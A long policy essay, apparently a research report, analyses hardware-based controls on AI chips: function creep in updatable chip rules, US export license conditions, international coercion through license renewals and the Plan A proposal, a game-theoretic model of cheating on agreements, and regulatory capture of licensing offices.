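| Chips work only in approved places | Trusted servers near the data centers | Code that times the servers' replies | A signature, or a decision by whoever runs the servers |
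| Chips run only models with approved safeguards | None | Code that recognizes approved models | A signature for each model |
| No outputs of a certain kind | None for simple patterns, possibly a faster processor for judging text | A detector for each kind | A signature on a new list of patterns |
| No unapproved customers | None | Code that demands a license | A license granted or withheld |

All the added rules were first proposed for legitimate reasons. Aarne and Petrie list location limits, licenses, approved models and a block on risky biological data as ways to keep chips from malicious users. They think fairly simple detectors on the guarantee processor might be able to recognize such data. But code that compares data with a list works the same way whatever is on the list, so approvers who installed it to block pathogen data could use it to block songs by signing a different list.

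Required safeguards can turn into content rules because people disagree about what "safety" means. Aarne and Petrie note that some notions of safety, such as whether a model is biased or produces misinformation, are disputed within and between countries and are not clearly matters of international security. They exclude those notions, but the chip would accept a ruleset that included them.

The customer rule differs most from a limit on computing, and it is one of the easiest to build because the chip only has to check for a license. The same code could enforce any other condition an official attaches to the license, including payment.

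A chip whose firmware accepts only a number within a fixed range would refuse every rule in the table except the lower cap.

### Cleanfeed, TraceTogether and Apple's photo scanner

In June 2004 the British telephone company BT began to block web pages that a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, had listed for showing child sexual abuse. The filter became known as Cleanfeed. In July 2011 Richard Arnold, a High Court judge, ruled that BT must also use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films, and he issued the order that October. He found the order proportionate partly because BT already used the technology for another purpose. BT had estimated the cost at about £5,000, plus £100 for each later addition.

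In October 2014 Arnold ordered BT and four other internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit Cartier and Montblanc goods. British law provided specifically for blocking orders in copyright cases but not in trademark cases, so he relied on the courts' general power to grant injunctions. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that trademark owners must pay the providers' costs of blocking.

Cleanfeed is a borderline case of function creep. Arnold heard both sides and published his reasons, so the change was not imperceptible. But Parliament never voted on whether a filter for images of child abuse should also be used to protect watchmakers. Extending Cleanfeed is similar in cost to extending chip rules, because adding a site to a blocking list resembles signing a new list of patterns. Control is less similar, because one national court could order the change to Cleanfeed, whereas a chip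 ruleset needs several approvers.

In March 2020 Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby, to help health officials trace coronavirus infections. Ministers said the government would use the data only for contact tracing. On January 4, 2021, a minister of state, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. By then almost 80% of residents were using the app or a matching token, and the police had already requested data in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

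Singapore's police could demand TraceTogether data without any change to the app, because criminal procedure law already let them demand data of any kind. The minister responsible for the app said he had not thought of that law when he made his promise. Governed chips could be exposed in the same way. A court or tax office might want the logs that guarantee processors keep to count operations, and could order them handed over without any update to the chip.

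Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos, often cited as a third example, was dropped before any creep took place. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Apple said the list would include only fingerprints supplied by child-protection organizations in at least two countries, a safeguard much like requiring two approvers to sign a rule. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, and many critics predicted that governments would demand searches for other material. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it postponed the plan in September and dropped it in December 2022. An Apple executive later gave much the same reason as the critics, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to scanning for others. This is good evidence that Apple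 came to find the danger credible despite having an incentive to defend its design, though it doesn't show what governments would have done.

### How US chip licenses gained new conditions

US licensing of AI chip exports shows that rules on AI computing can spread without special hardware. The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips above certain performance thresholds that were going to China. Since November 2023, the license requirement has also depended on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country therefore needs a license.

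According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the AI Diffusion rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 gave countries and companies access to the best chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation setting out this requirement.

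The conditions on customers do appear in a government text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It comes from the office of the Commerce Department that handles export licenses, and it covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. An exporter who wants to sell them in China or Macau no longer faces a presumption of refusal if it certifies, among other things, that:

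- the buyer screens its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely;
- the government has a list of remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran;
- cloud customers will not pass on models trained on the chips to anyone the exporter has not disclosed, unless the government agrees;
- the computing power sold to China and Macau is at most 50% of what American customers have received in the same product;
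- the sales will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need.

The screening conditions, like the original controls, are meant to keep advanced computing away from the Chinese military. The last two conditions protect American chip buyers. The bureau also gives a security reason for them, that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States. But a rule about whose order a factory fills first is industrial policy, and the 2022 controls had no such rule.

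The government seems to collect its share of revenue through customs, as the January rule does not mention one. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that US tariffs rose at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds, and Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* puts the government's share at 25%. The rule also requires a laboratory in the United States to test chips from every shipment before export, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where the government can charge a tariff. US law forbids the bureau to charge a fee for an export license, which may explain why the government uses a tariff.

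The bureau published all these conditions in the official gazette. But the export control statute exempts such rules from public comment, and the rule containing them took effect the day it was published. The conditions attracted little protest because they came with a loosening of the controls.

In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses, which had been unclear since the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. In November, after a scandal at Nvidia, the bureau extended its rules to chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Data centers now need a license for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to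 companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

These last changes extend the reach of the controls but keep their purpose, so they are not function creep in Koops's sense. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the November rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

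An export license binds the seller at the time of the sale. The Next Web notes that the May guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips that were already running. If those chips had needed an operating license, the same guidance could have stopped them within one license period. With updatable rules, conditions like these could therefore apply to every chip already sold, even if its owner had met all the conditions in force at the time of purchase.

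### The slippery-slope argument

Opponents of chip rules often say that a training cap would gradually lead to control of everything people compute. This argument is usually too vague to assess, but *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) offers a way to make it precise. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision you oppose. Being able to draw a clear line between the two decisions does not remove this risk, because other people may not want to draw the line there.

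For AI chips the argument has four premises:

1. Governments require chips that enforce a training cap and accept new rules by signed update.
2. Once those chips are in use, it costs much less to impose rules on content or customers than it did before.
3. People with influence over the approvers will at some point want such rules.
4. Enough approvers will agree, and no veto, law or fixed part of the chip will stop them.

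If all four are true, a person who wants only the cap has a reason to oppose it.

Volokh illustrates the second premise with street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras but no face recognition, and 60% want both, and that 30% of each of the last two groups object to the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, but a proposal for cameras alone passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about expense disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted cameras but no face recognition helped bring about the result they liked least, although nobody changed their mind about surveillance.

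The expensive parts of a flexHEG are the guarantee processor and its enclosure, and both would already be in place to enforce the computing cap. Adding a customer rule would then require some code and an office to issue licenses. The second premise is therefore strong for customer rules. It is weaker for content rules, because a detector for anything subtler than a fixed pattern would be hard to build and would make mistakes.

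Another of Volokh's mechanisms, "enforcement need", fits the American record better. Some people dislike a law but dislike seeing it broken even more, so once it exists they support harsher measures to enforce it. The US controls spread from chips to parent companies to remote users mostly because buyers found ways around each version. A cap on training runs would also invite evasion. Developers might split a run among several companies, for instance, which would give officials a good reason to ask who owns the companies.

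Volokh also describes slippery slopes that depend on attitudes. A rule can make people see an activity as a privilege that the government grants, or each change can seem too small to fight. Updates every three months would favor the second kind, because most of them would be dull.

The third premise is easy to accept, since the film industry, the police and the Treasury all found uses for systems built for other purposes. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra gives the example of police departments that introduce facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. Vipra adds that chip controls could fail at their original purpose, because they would push other countries to make their own chips, and that governments and companies would still keep their new powers.

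The conclusion also depends on what would happen without the chips. If a government would impose customer conditions anyway, the chips don't make those conditions more likely. The United States has imposed customer conditions on exports without any on-chip rules, so the chips would mainly add the power to enforce new conditions after the sale. No government has comparable rules about what an AI chip may produce, so the chips could have a larger effect on content rules.

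### Systems that kept to their purpose

Since 2005, cameras above German motorways have photographed the license plates of trucks to enforce a toll. The toll law forbids any other use of the data, even by police with a court order. In the first year, the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, proposed opening the data to the police. Investigators later wanted access while searching for a man who had shot at hundreds of trucks over several years. The law did not change, and in 2013 the police caught him using their own plate readers. Volokh's cost mechanism should have worked here, since the cameras were already in place and the cause was popular. The fourth premise failed because the legislature had written the limit into law in advance and nobody assembled a majority to remove it.

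Germany's coronavirus app, released in June 2020, had the same purpose as Singapore's but a different design. Phones exchanged random codes that changed every few minutes, and the authorities had no list connecting the codes to people, so the police had nothing useful to ask for.

Canada tests Volokh's main example, which is that a register of guns makes them easier to confiscate. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. Canada abolished its register of rifles and shotguns in 2012. Eight years later it banned about 1,500 models of assault-style firearms, so the register did not lead to the ban and was not needed for it. Controls on chips can also shrink, as the fate of the AI Diffusion rule shows.

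Four or five cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and so are Cleanfeed and TraceTogether. Histories of function creep also overrepresent cases where it happened, because people have little reason to write about a system that keeps to its purpose. Suppose new purposes are proposed for 50 of 200 monitoring systems and adopted for 10. A reader of the literature would find ten cases of creep and might conclude that it nearly always happens, when the true rate is one in five proposals and one in twenty systems. In 2003, Volokh asked for case studies in which a slide seemed plausible but did not occur. Those would be more useful for judging chip rules than another account of Cleanfeed.

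### Why chip rules might stay narrow

A crude filter can stay in force for years despite its mistakes, even if a general censor inside the chip is unlikely because a chip cannot detect what people do with its results. The Cleanfeed blocking system stayed in use after December 2008, when the list behind it briefly included a Wikipedia article about a rock album because of the album's cover, and many British users found that they could no longer edit Wikipedia.

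Because the chip can't distinguish a security researcher from a thief, officials will also want to know who is renting it. Aarne and Petrie note that a trusted third party could supply the chip with the context of each request, but warn that this would give the third party great power over users.

A second reply is that if every approver must sign a new rule, a filter for political speech needs the consent of rival governments with opposite ideas of what to filter. In Volokh's example 60% of the vote was enough, but here one refusal blocks the rule. This is a strong protection for an international ruleset, although approvers could still trade, each accepting a rule it dislikes in return for one it wants.

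The protection disappears when one government acts alone, and that may well happen first. Aarne and Petrie expect that export controls could be among the earliest uses of such technology, and note that a mechanism that enforces one country's controls does not need other countries' trust. All the new conditions on US chip exports came from one government. Aarne and Petrie also discuss licenses that each government would issue for chips on its own territory. No foreign approver would have a say in these licenses, and a government could use them against opponents at home.

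A third reply is that chip regulation is much more ordinary than its critics think. Scott Alexander argues this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post defending Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. Under the deal, chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and either country could eventually halt the chips. Alexander compares it with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and the country has not become a police state. There are fewer chip factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to regulate.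 Alexander expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are.

The comparison with medicine regulation counts against predictions of dictatorship, and it is good evidence that registration and inspection can stay within one industry for decades. It is weaker evidence about updatable rules, because the government can't change what a pill does after the pharmacy has sold it. A pharmacist who thinks a new rule is unlawful can disobey it and argue in court, whereas a chip that enforces the rule itself stops working. The medicine databases have also attracted other users, such as the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which demanded records from Oregon's database without a warrant. A federal judge ruled against the agency in 2014, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2017.

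Alexander also points out that the Trump administration adopted several controls in January 2026 that people would have called dystopian in Plan A, such as checks on chipmakers' customers and on the customers' customers. The published rule contains these, but it applies only to exporters who want licenses for China and Macau. It does not require a company selling chips in Texas to screen anyone, whereas Plan A would cover all buyers. Alexander argues that such controls are nothing to worry about because hardly anyone noticed the January rule. But Koops uses "imperceptible" to describe changes that hardly anyone notices, so the lack of attention supports the critics at least as much.

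Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would end the training of new models that anyone can download, and it might put a temporary tax on consumer hardware. A less idealistic government could also adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

Volokh suggests making a later, broader step harder before taking the first one. A city that wants cameras without face recognition can buy cameras that do not work with it, and a constitutional right can let people vote for a modest restriction without fear of a total ban. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, write protections into their laws or constitutions, and keep enforcement off personal devices. The German toll law suggests that such a commitment can hold against a popular cause. Firmware that accepts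 only a number within a fixed range would be a stronger safeguard, because approvers who later wanted to add a customer list would have to wait years for new chips to replace the old ones.

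## Pressure on other countries by whoever controls the updates

A government that licenses chips in other countries can withhold the licenses over disputes that have nothing to do with AI. For example, it could do so to win a trade concession or to punish a country for hosting a rival's military base. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), which describes how a state can use its control over a hub in a shared network to spy on others or cut them off.

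Farrell and Newman describe two powers of a state that can reach a hub. It can collect the information passing through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had put under sanctions.

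### Which of the conditions chip updates meet

A state can use a network to pressure other countries only if traffic runs through a few hubs that others can't easily avoid. The state also needs legal authority over a hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority.

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so buyers already depend on a few suppliers. That dependence normally ends with the sale, and a country hit by an export ban can keep using the chips it has. But if licenses and rulesets expire, a chip needs a new signature every few months for as long as it runs, so its owner depends on the signer much as a bank depends on SWIFT.

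Legal authority over the hub depends on who signs.

| Who signs | Who can stop another country's chips | Cost of refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| One manufacturer | The company, or a government that can give it orders | Lost sales |
| One exporting government | That government | Lost sales for its companies |
| Several governments, with all needed for a renewal | Any one of them | Its own chips lock too |
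| Several governments, with a majority enough for a renewal | A group large enough to prevent a majority | The group's own chips lock too |
| Several governments, with any one enough for a license | Only all of them together | Little |

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting an operating license from any one of a set of major states keep a chip running, so nobody could disable a country's chips unless all of those states agreed to withhold licenses. This is a strong defense against coercion, but it weakens enforcement to the same degree, because a smuggler would need a license from only one friendly government.

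The United States has the laws and agencies to use its authority over American chipmakers. The Treasury's sanctions office and the Commerce Department's licensing bureau already apply their rules to companies abroad. Some experts want the United States to use chip access for bargaining. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a joint slowdown of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as facing a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls on chips and computing, with a middle path more likely than either. Under the transactional approach, the United States would treat the controls as something to trade.

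A data diode would prevent spying through the update channel, but some governance schemes need information to flow out. A license office, for example, would learn at least which chips were running and who owned them.

### Three cut-offs by technology companies

No government has yet locked another country's AI chips this way. The nearest precedents are online services that a provider can withdraw from customers abroad.

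In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The first person sanctioned was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout. The company acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but declined to explain how it came about, so it is unclear whether Microsoft decided to close the account or the court agreed to this to protect everyone else's accounts. In either case, US sanctions on one foreign official were enough to end his access to his email. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the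 court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on July 18, 2025, and within days Microsoft had cut off its employees' email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European rules, although neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off, and had denied Nayara access to data and services it had paid for. Microsoft restored the accounts after about a week and said it was talking with the European Union about keeping the service going. A government can therefore put pressure on organizations abroad through a company based in another country, provided the company depends on that government's market.

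In February 2026 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, began to serve only registered satellite terminals in Ukraine, at the Ukrainian government's request. Russian forces there had been using Starlink terminals obtained through intermediaries, and had mounted some of the terminals on drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said the cut-off had been a disaster for Russian command at the front. A Russian deputy defense minister said it had not affected drone operations. Beskrestnov also acknowledged problems for Ukrainian units that had been slow to submit lists of their own terminals.

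The Starlink list worked much like an operating license, since a terminal that was not on it stopped working wherever it was. Ukraine wanted to weaken an enemy in wartime, which many supporters of chip licenses also want to be able to do. It was not trying to extract a concession, but the same list would have worked for that too.

In all three cases, one company could cut off the customer by itself. Requiring several governments to sign jointly would have made that much harder. On the other hand, Nayara could sue Microsoft in India because Microsoft does business there, but an Indian court could not order a foreign government to sign a chip license.

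### How suspicion hurt sales of the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 by requiring a license, then said in July that it would grant licenses. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature.

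Nvidia denied that its chips contained anything of the kind, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials reportedly pressed large technology companies to justify buying the H20 and discouraged new orders. In late August Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips that quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million.

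Suspicion of a backdoor was only one reason Nvidia lost sales in China. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security inquiry was a convenient way to encourage them. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had irritated Chinese officials in July by saying that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nobody knows how many chips it would have sold without the backdoor allegations. But the case shows that a buyer's government can act on the possibility of a remote shutdown feature that no one has demonstrated, and that the seller has no quick way to prove the feature is absent.

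A chip with an openly disclosed license mechanism would face this objection from the start. An open-source guarantee processor would help, because a suspicious buyer could check that the shutdown works only as described. A buyer worried about the shutdown itself would probably still want its own key, or a license arrangement in which a government it trusts can always grant a license.

### Refusing renewals to win concessions

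An approver under a joint ruleset can put pressure on the others without breaking any rule. If renewals need its signature, it can wait until the current ruleset is about to expire and demand something in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie warn that approvers could use this to "extract excessive concessions from others". One plausible demand appears in their discussion of votes on new rules, where a coalition might try to force the leading AI developer to share its technology.

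How long other countries have to bargain depends on the renewal schedule. If licenses last 90 days and chips renew them after 45, those countries have 45 days after renewals are cut off before the first chips stop. If chips must renew every ten minutes, the countries have no time to bargain, and would have to agree to terms in advance or lose the use of their chips while they negotiate.

In the basic arrangement, an approver that refuses to renew the ruleset also locks its own chips. It can still credibly threaten to refuse if it depends less on AI than the others do. A state with 2% of the world's governed chips and a veto over renewals could stop the other 98% while losing little itself. If a majority could extend the ruleset, only a coalition could block renewal.

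Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules. Such an approver would lose nothing by refusing to sign an update, which also makes its threat to refuse believable. Other states might doubt that a government would shut down its own AI industry over a trade dispute, but they would have no reason for that doubt if its own chips would keep working.

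A state can also gain a temporary advantage over the others without finding any flaw. If all approvers sign a stricter ruleset, one of them can quietly delay installing it until the rest have done so. Rollback protection then prevents the others from returning to the looser rules, which the delaying state still has. Aarne and Petrie raise this as a problem for agreements that rely on states reporting their version. Expiry dates limit the advantage to the time before the old ruleset expires.

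### Plan A's mutual halt power

Plan A, published in July 2026 as part of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would deliberately give rival states the power to stop each other's chips. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The world then delays superintelligence until 2040 and "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

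The name refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critical but sympathetic essay, explains that nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, and American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centers would be in Canada, and its chips would need such messages from the United States. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centers and stop sending the messages. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the underlying principle is that progress should be reversible, so computing power built after the deal should not outlive it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the cryptographic version is the eventual goal and that cruder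 kill switches could be used until it is ready.

A state that refuses to renew a shared ruleset locks its own chips at once. Under Plan A, by contrast, a state that stops sending messages affects only its rival, and it is restrained by the expectation that the rival will stop too.

Forethought doubts that either side would use this power even against a real violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could halt all the data centers on both sides, at enormous economic cost, or keep its own running and join the race. Fear of retaliation would keep each side in Plan A from punishing a violation, just as it keeps nuclear powers from firing. The violator might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism on its chips, a danger Aarne and Petrie also describe.

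If Forethought is right, the power is also a poor tool for everyday coercion, since a government unwilling to halt its rival's chips over superintelligence would be very unlikely to do so over trade. But a state could delay some of the regular messages the chips need. It could stop one data center for a day, call it a technical fault, and see how the other side responds. These smaller halts carry little risk and would be much more tempting in a trade dispute than destroying an industry.

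China would have more to fear than the United States if the two countries halted all the chips they could. According to Forethought, the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Countries also keep some chips in cold storage, out of their rivals' reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. The United States holds 80% of the stored chips and China holds 8%. If both sides halted all the other chips, the United States would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much.

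Other countries would have even less protection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* expects the remaining countries to join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that follow the rules in exchange for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. If the same halt power covered their chips, a country such as Brazil could not stop an American or Chinese data center in return and, unlike Nayara, would have nobody to sue.

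Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such countries are not powerless. In Friedman's view, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have leverage and would bargain over sovereignty, exemptions and access to technology. *Introducing Plan A* describes the places outside the United States and China that design and make AI chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman is surely right about the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, but the argument is much weaker for countries that only buy chips.

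Forethought also points out that a third AI power complicates the mutual threat. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European violation, and China and Europe could conspire against the United States.

### When cheating pays, and what threats add

Aarne and Petrie use a small mathematical model to ask whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. If a side breaks the agreement in secret, the other eventually finds out and a race begins. Winning the race has a value greater than 1, while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a major war or the loss of control over AI. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

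value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first defector wins < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the value of winning by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so to deter cheating, the first defector's chance of winning must stay below 1/1.35, or about 74%. Their main text rounds this to 75%, but at exactly 75% the result is 1.35 × 0.75 = 1.0125, and cheating would be very slightly better than complying.

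The result depends heavily on the first number.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the first defector's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a side would cheat even if its rival noticed immediately and both sides were equally likely to win the race. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for winning, but say that states which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. They also make an algebra error when they write that cooperation is stable, whatever the odds of winning, once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. The correct threshold is 1 minus that fraction, so if winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is 33% instead of 67%. Correcting the error strengthens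 their conclusion, because cooperation becomes safe at a lower risk of catastrophe than they state.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also favors it. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% in the first row would fall to about 68%.

The model also applies to joining an agreement. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. It would therefore stay out unless the other side offered concessions that made membership worth more than 1.08. If it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, it would join even without concessions.

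Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification is probably more stable than an enforced ruleset, because under verification a country can stop complying immediately if another country defects, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning near 50%.

But the model contains only cooperation and secret defection, so it gives no payoff to a state that threatens to refuse to sign unless it is paid. Its numbers still give a rough idea of what such a threat might be worth. Suppose a refusal would end the agreement and start a race, and that the state making the threat has secretly freed its chips and would win 74% of the time. It would expect 1.35 × 0.74, or about 0.999, from carrying out the threat, almost the same as the 1 it would get under the agreement. Its victim would expect 1.35 × 0.26, or about 0.35. If concessions can move value from one side to the other, the victim should be willing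 to give up almost two-thirds of what the agreement is worth to it.

With an even chance of winning, both sides would expect 0.675 from a race. The victim might still concede up to about a third, but carrying out the threat would hurt the other side just as much, so the victim would have good reason to doubt it and refuse. An agreement that passes the stability test can therefore still leave one side open to extortion, especially if it only just passes. Real threats would be less clear-cut, because a short lockout might end in a settlement before any race began.

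### Whether coercion defeats itself

The usual reply to these worries is that a government that uses chips for coercion will soon lose its customers, because its targets will build their own chips or buy from someone else, and that this threat should restrain it. All the cases above give this argument some support. The International Criminal Court turned to German software, Nayara went to court and looked for other suppliers, and Chinese officials steered buyers away from the H20 before anyone had switched one off.

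Chips are much harder to replace than email. Nayara could move to another email provider within days. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to displace the old ones. China is better placed to replace American chips than almost any other country, yet Forethought still judged it to be well behind in computing power about four years after the United States began its broad controls on chips for China in October 2022.

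Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, provide a longer record. In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat captain whom Japan had detained, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped. China denied having imposed an embargo. Japan invested in an Australian mine and other suppliers, and over roughly a decade reduced China's share of its imports from about 90% to about 60%. This supports the reply that the pressure would push Japan away. Yet fifteen years of warning did not remove China's leverage. In October 2025 China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, and within weeks the United States agreed to a truce that included suspending one of its own export restrictions.

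A government may also care little about losing customers in ten years. If it expects AI to decide the balance of power before 2030, it would see a few years of control over rivals' chips as well worth the lost sales afterwards. Self-restraint is therefore weakest among the governments that take advanced AI most seriously, which are also the most likely to adopt chip rules.

Competition between sellers would restrain a coercer sooner than new factories would. A country that distrusts American licenses could buy Chinese chips with no lock, if they were good enough and available. If the United States and China agreed to put all advanced chips under a common ruleset, the country would lose this option, its easiest way out. Aarne and Petrie mention in a footnote that states could deliberately distribute the chip supply chain so that no bloc could produce chips alone.

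Slow exit from an agreement has a benefit. If a state leaves by building ungoverned chips, the others have time to notice and react, whereas a sudden collapse could start a very dangerous race. But a state trying to escape extortion would have to wait just as long. It might instead try to remove the locks from the chips it already has, which designers are working to make harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an off-switch made of thousands of independent security blocks spread across a chip, each controlling logic the chip can't work without.

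Aarne and Petrie's best reply is that the alternative may be worse. If major governments came to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology, they would seek control over chips anyway, and the United States already restricts and monitors chip exports. A ruleset that needs several governments' signatures would then replace decisions that one government now makes alone. This is a sound argument for joint signing over a single national key, but it applies only if states agree to joint signing, and a national key is likely to come first.

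## Use of chip rules to gain power at home

A government that locks another country's chips risks retaliation, but it could use the same licenses against opponents at home, who usually can't retaliate. Capture means using a public power for the private or factional ends of those who control it. People use the word for three different things, which need different remedies.

### Industries, factions and insiders

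The economist George Stigler described capture by industry in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major US airlines since its creation in 1938. Large cloud companies could get a similar result by persuading a chip licensing office to require security audits that a company with 500 chips couldn't afford.

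In October 2025, when the AI developer Anthropic was calling for AI regulation, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Herrera and Nolan 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Such charges are hard to test, because a company that sincerely wants a safety rule may ask for the same rule as one that wants to burden its competitors.

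A faction such as a leader's circle, a party or a security service could capture the licensing office and use it against opponents. The office would still follow its procedures, and its signatures would be genuine.

Insiders can capture the licensing system without influencing policy. A few people who lawfully hold the keys, such as staff at the signing office or engineers at a chipmaker, can sign or withhold licenses on their own.

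| Who captures the licenses | How they deny chips to rivals | How they exempt favored projects | How they hide the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An industry | Audits and fees that only large companies can afford | Exceptions for data centers that already exist | Present the rule as a safety standard |
| A faction of government | Refuse or delay opponents' licenses | Let an ally or a security service exceed the training cap | Classify the reasons |
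| Insiders with the keys | Let a license lapse and blame a fault | Sign a secret license for their own chips | Keep no record |

Requiring three of five officials to sign a rule update is a good defense against a dishonest clerk. It does little to stop a faction whose leader appointed all five, and nothing to stop an industry that has persuaded them to approve the rules it wants.

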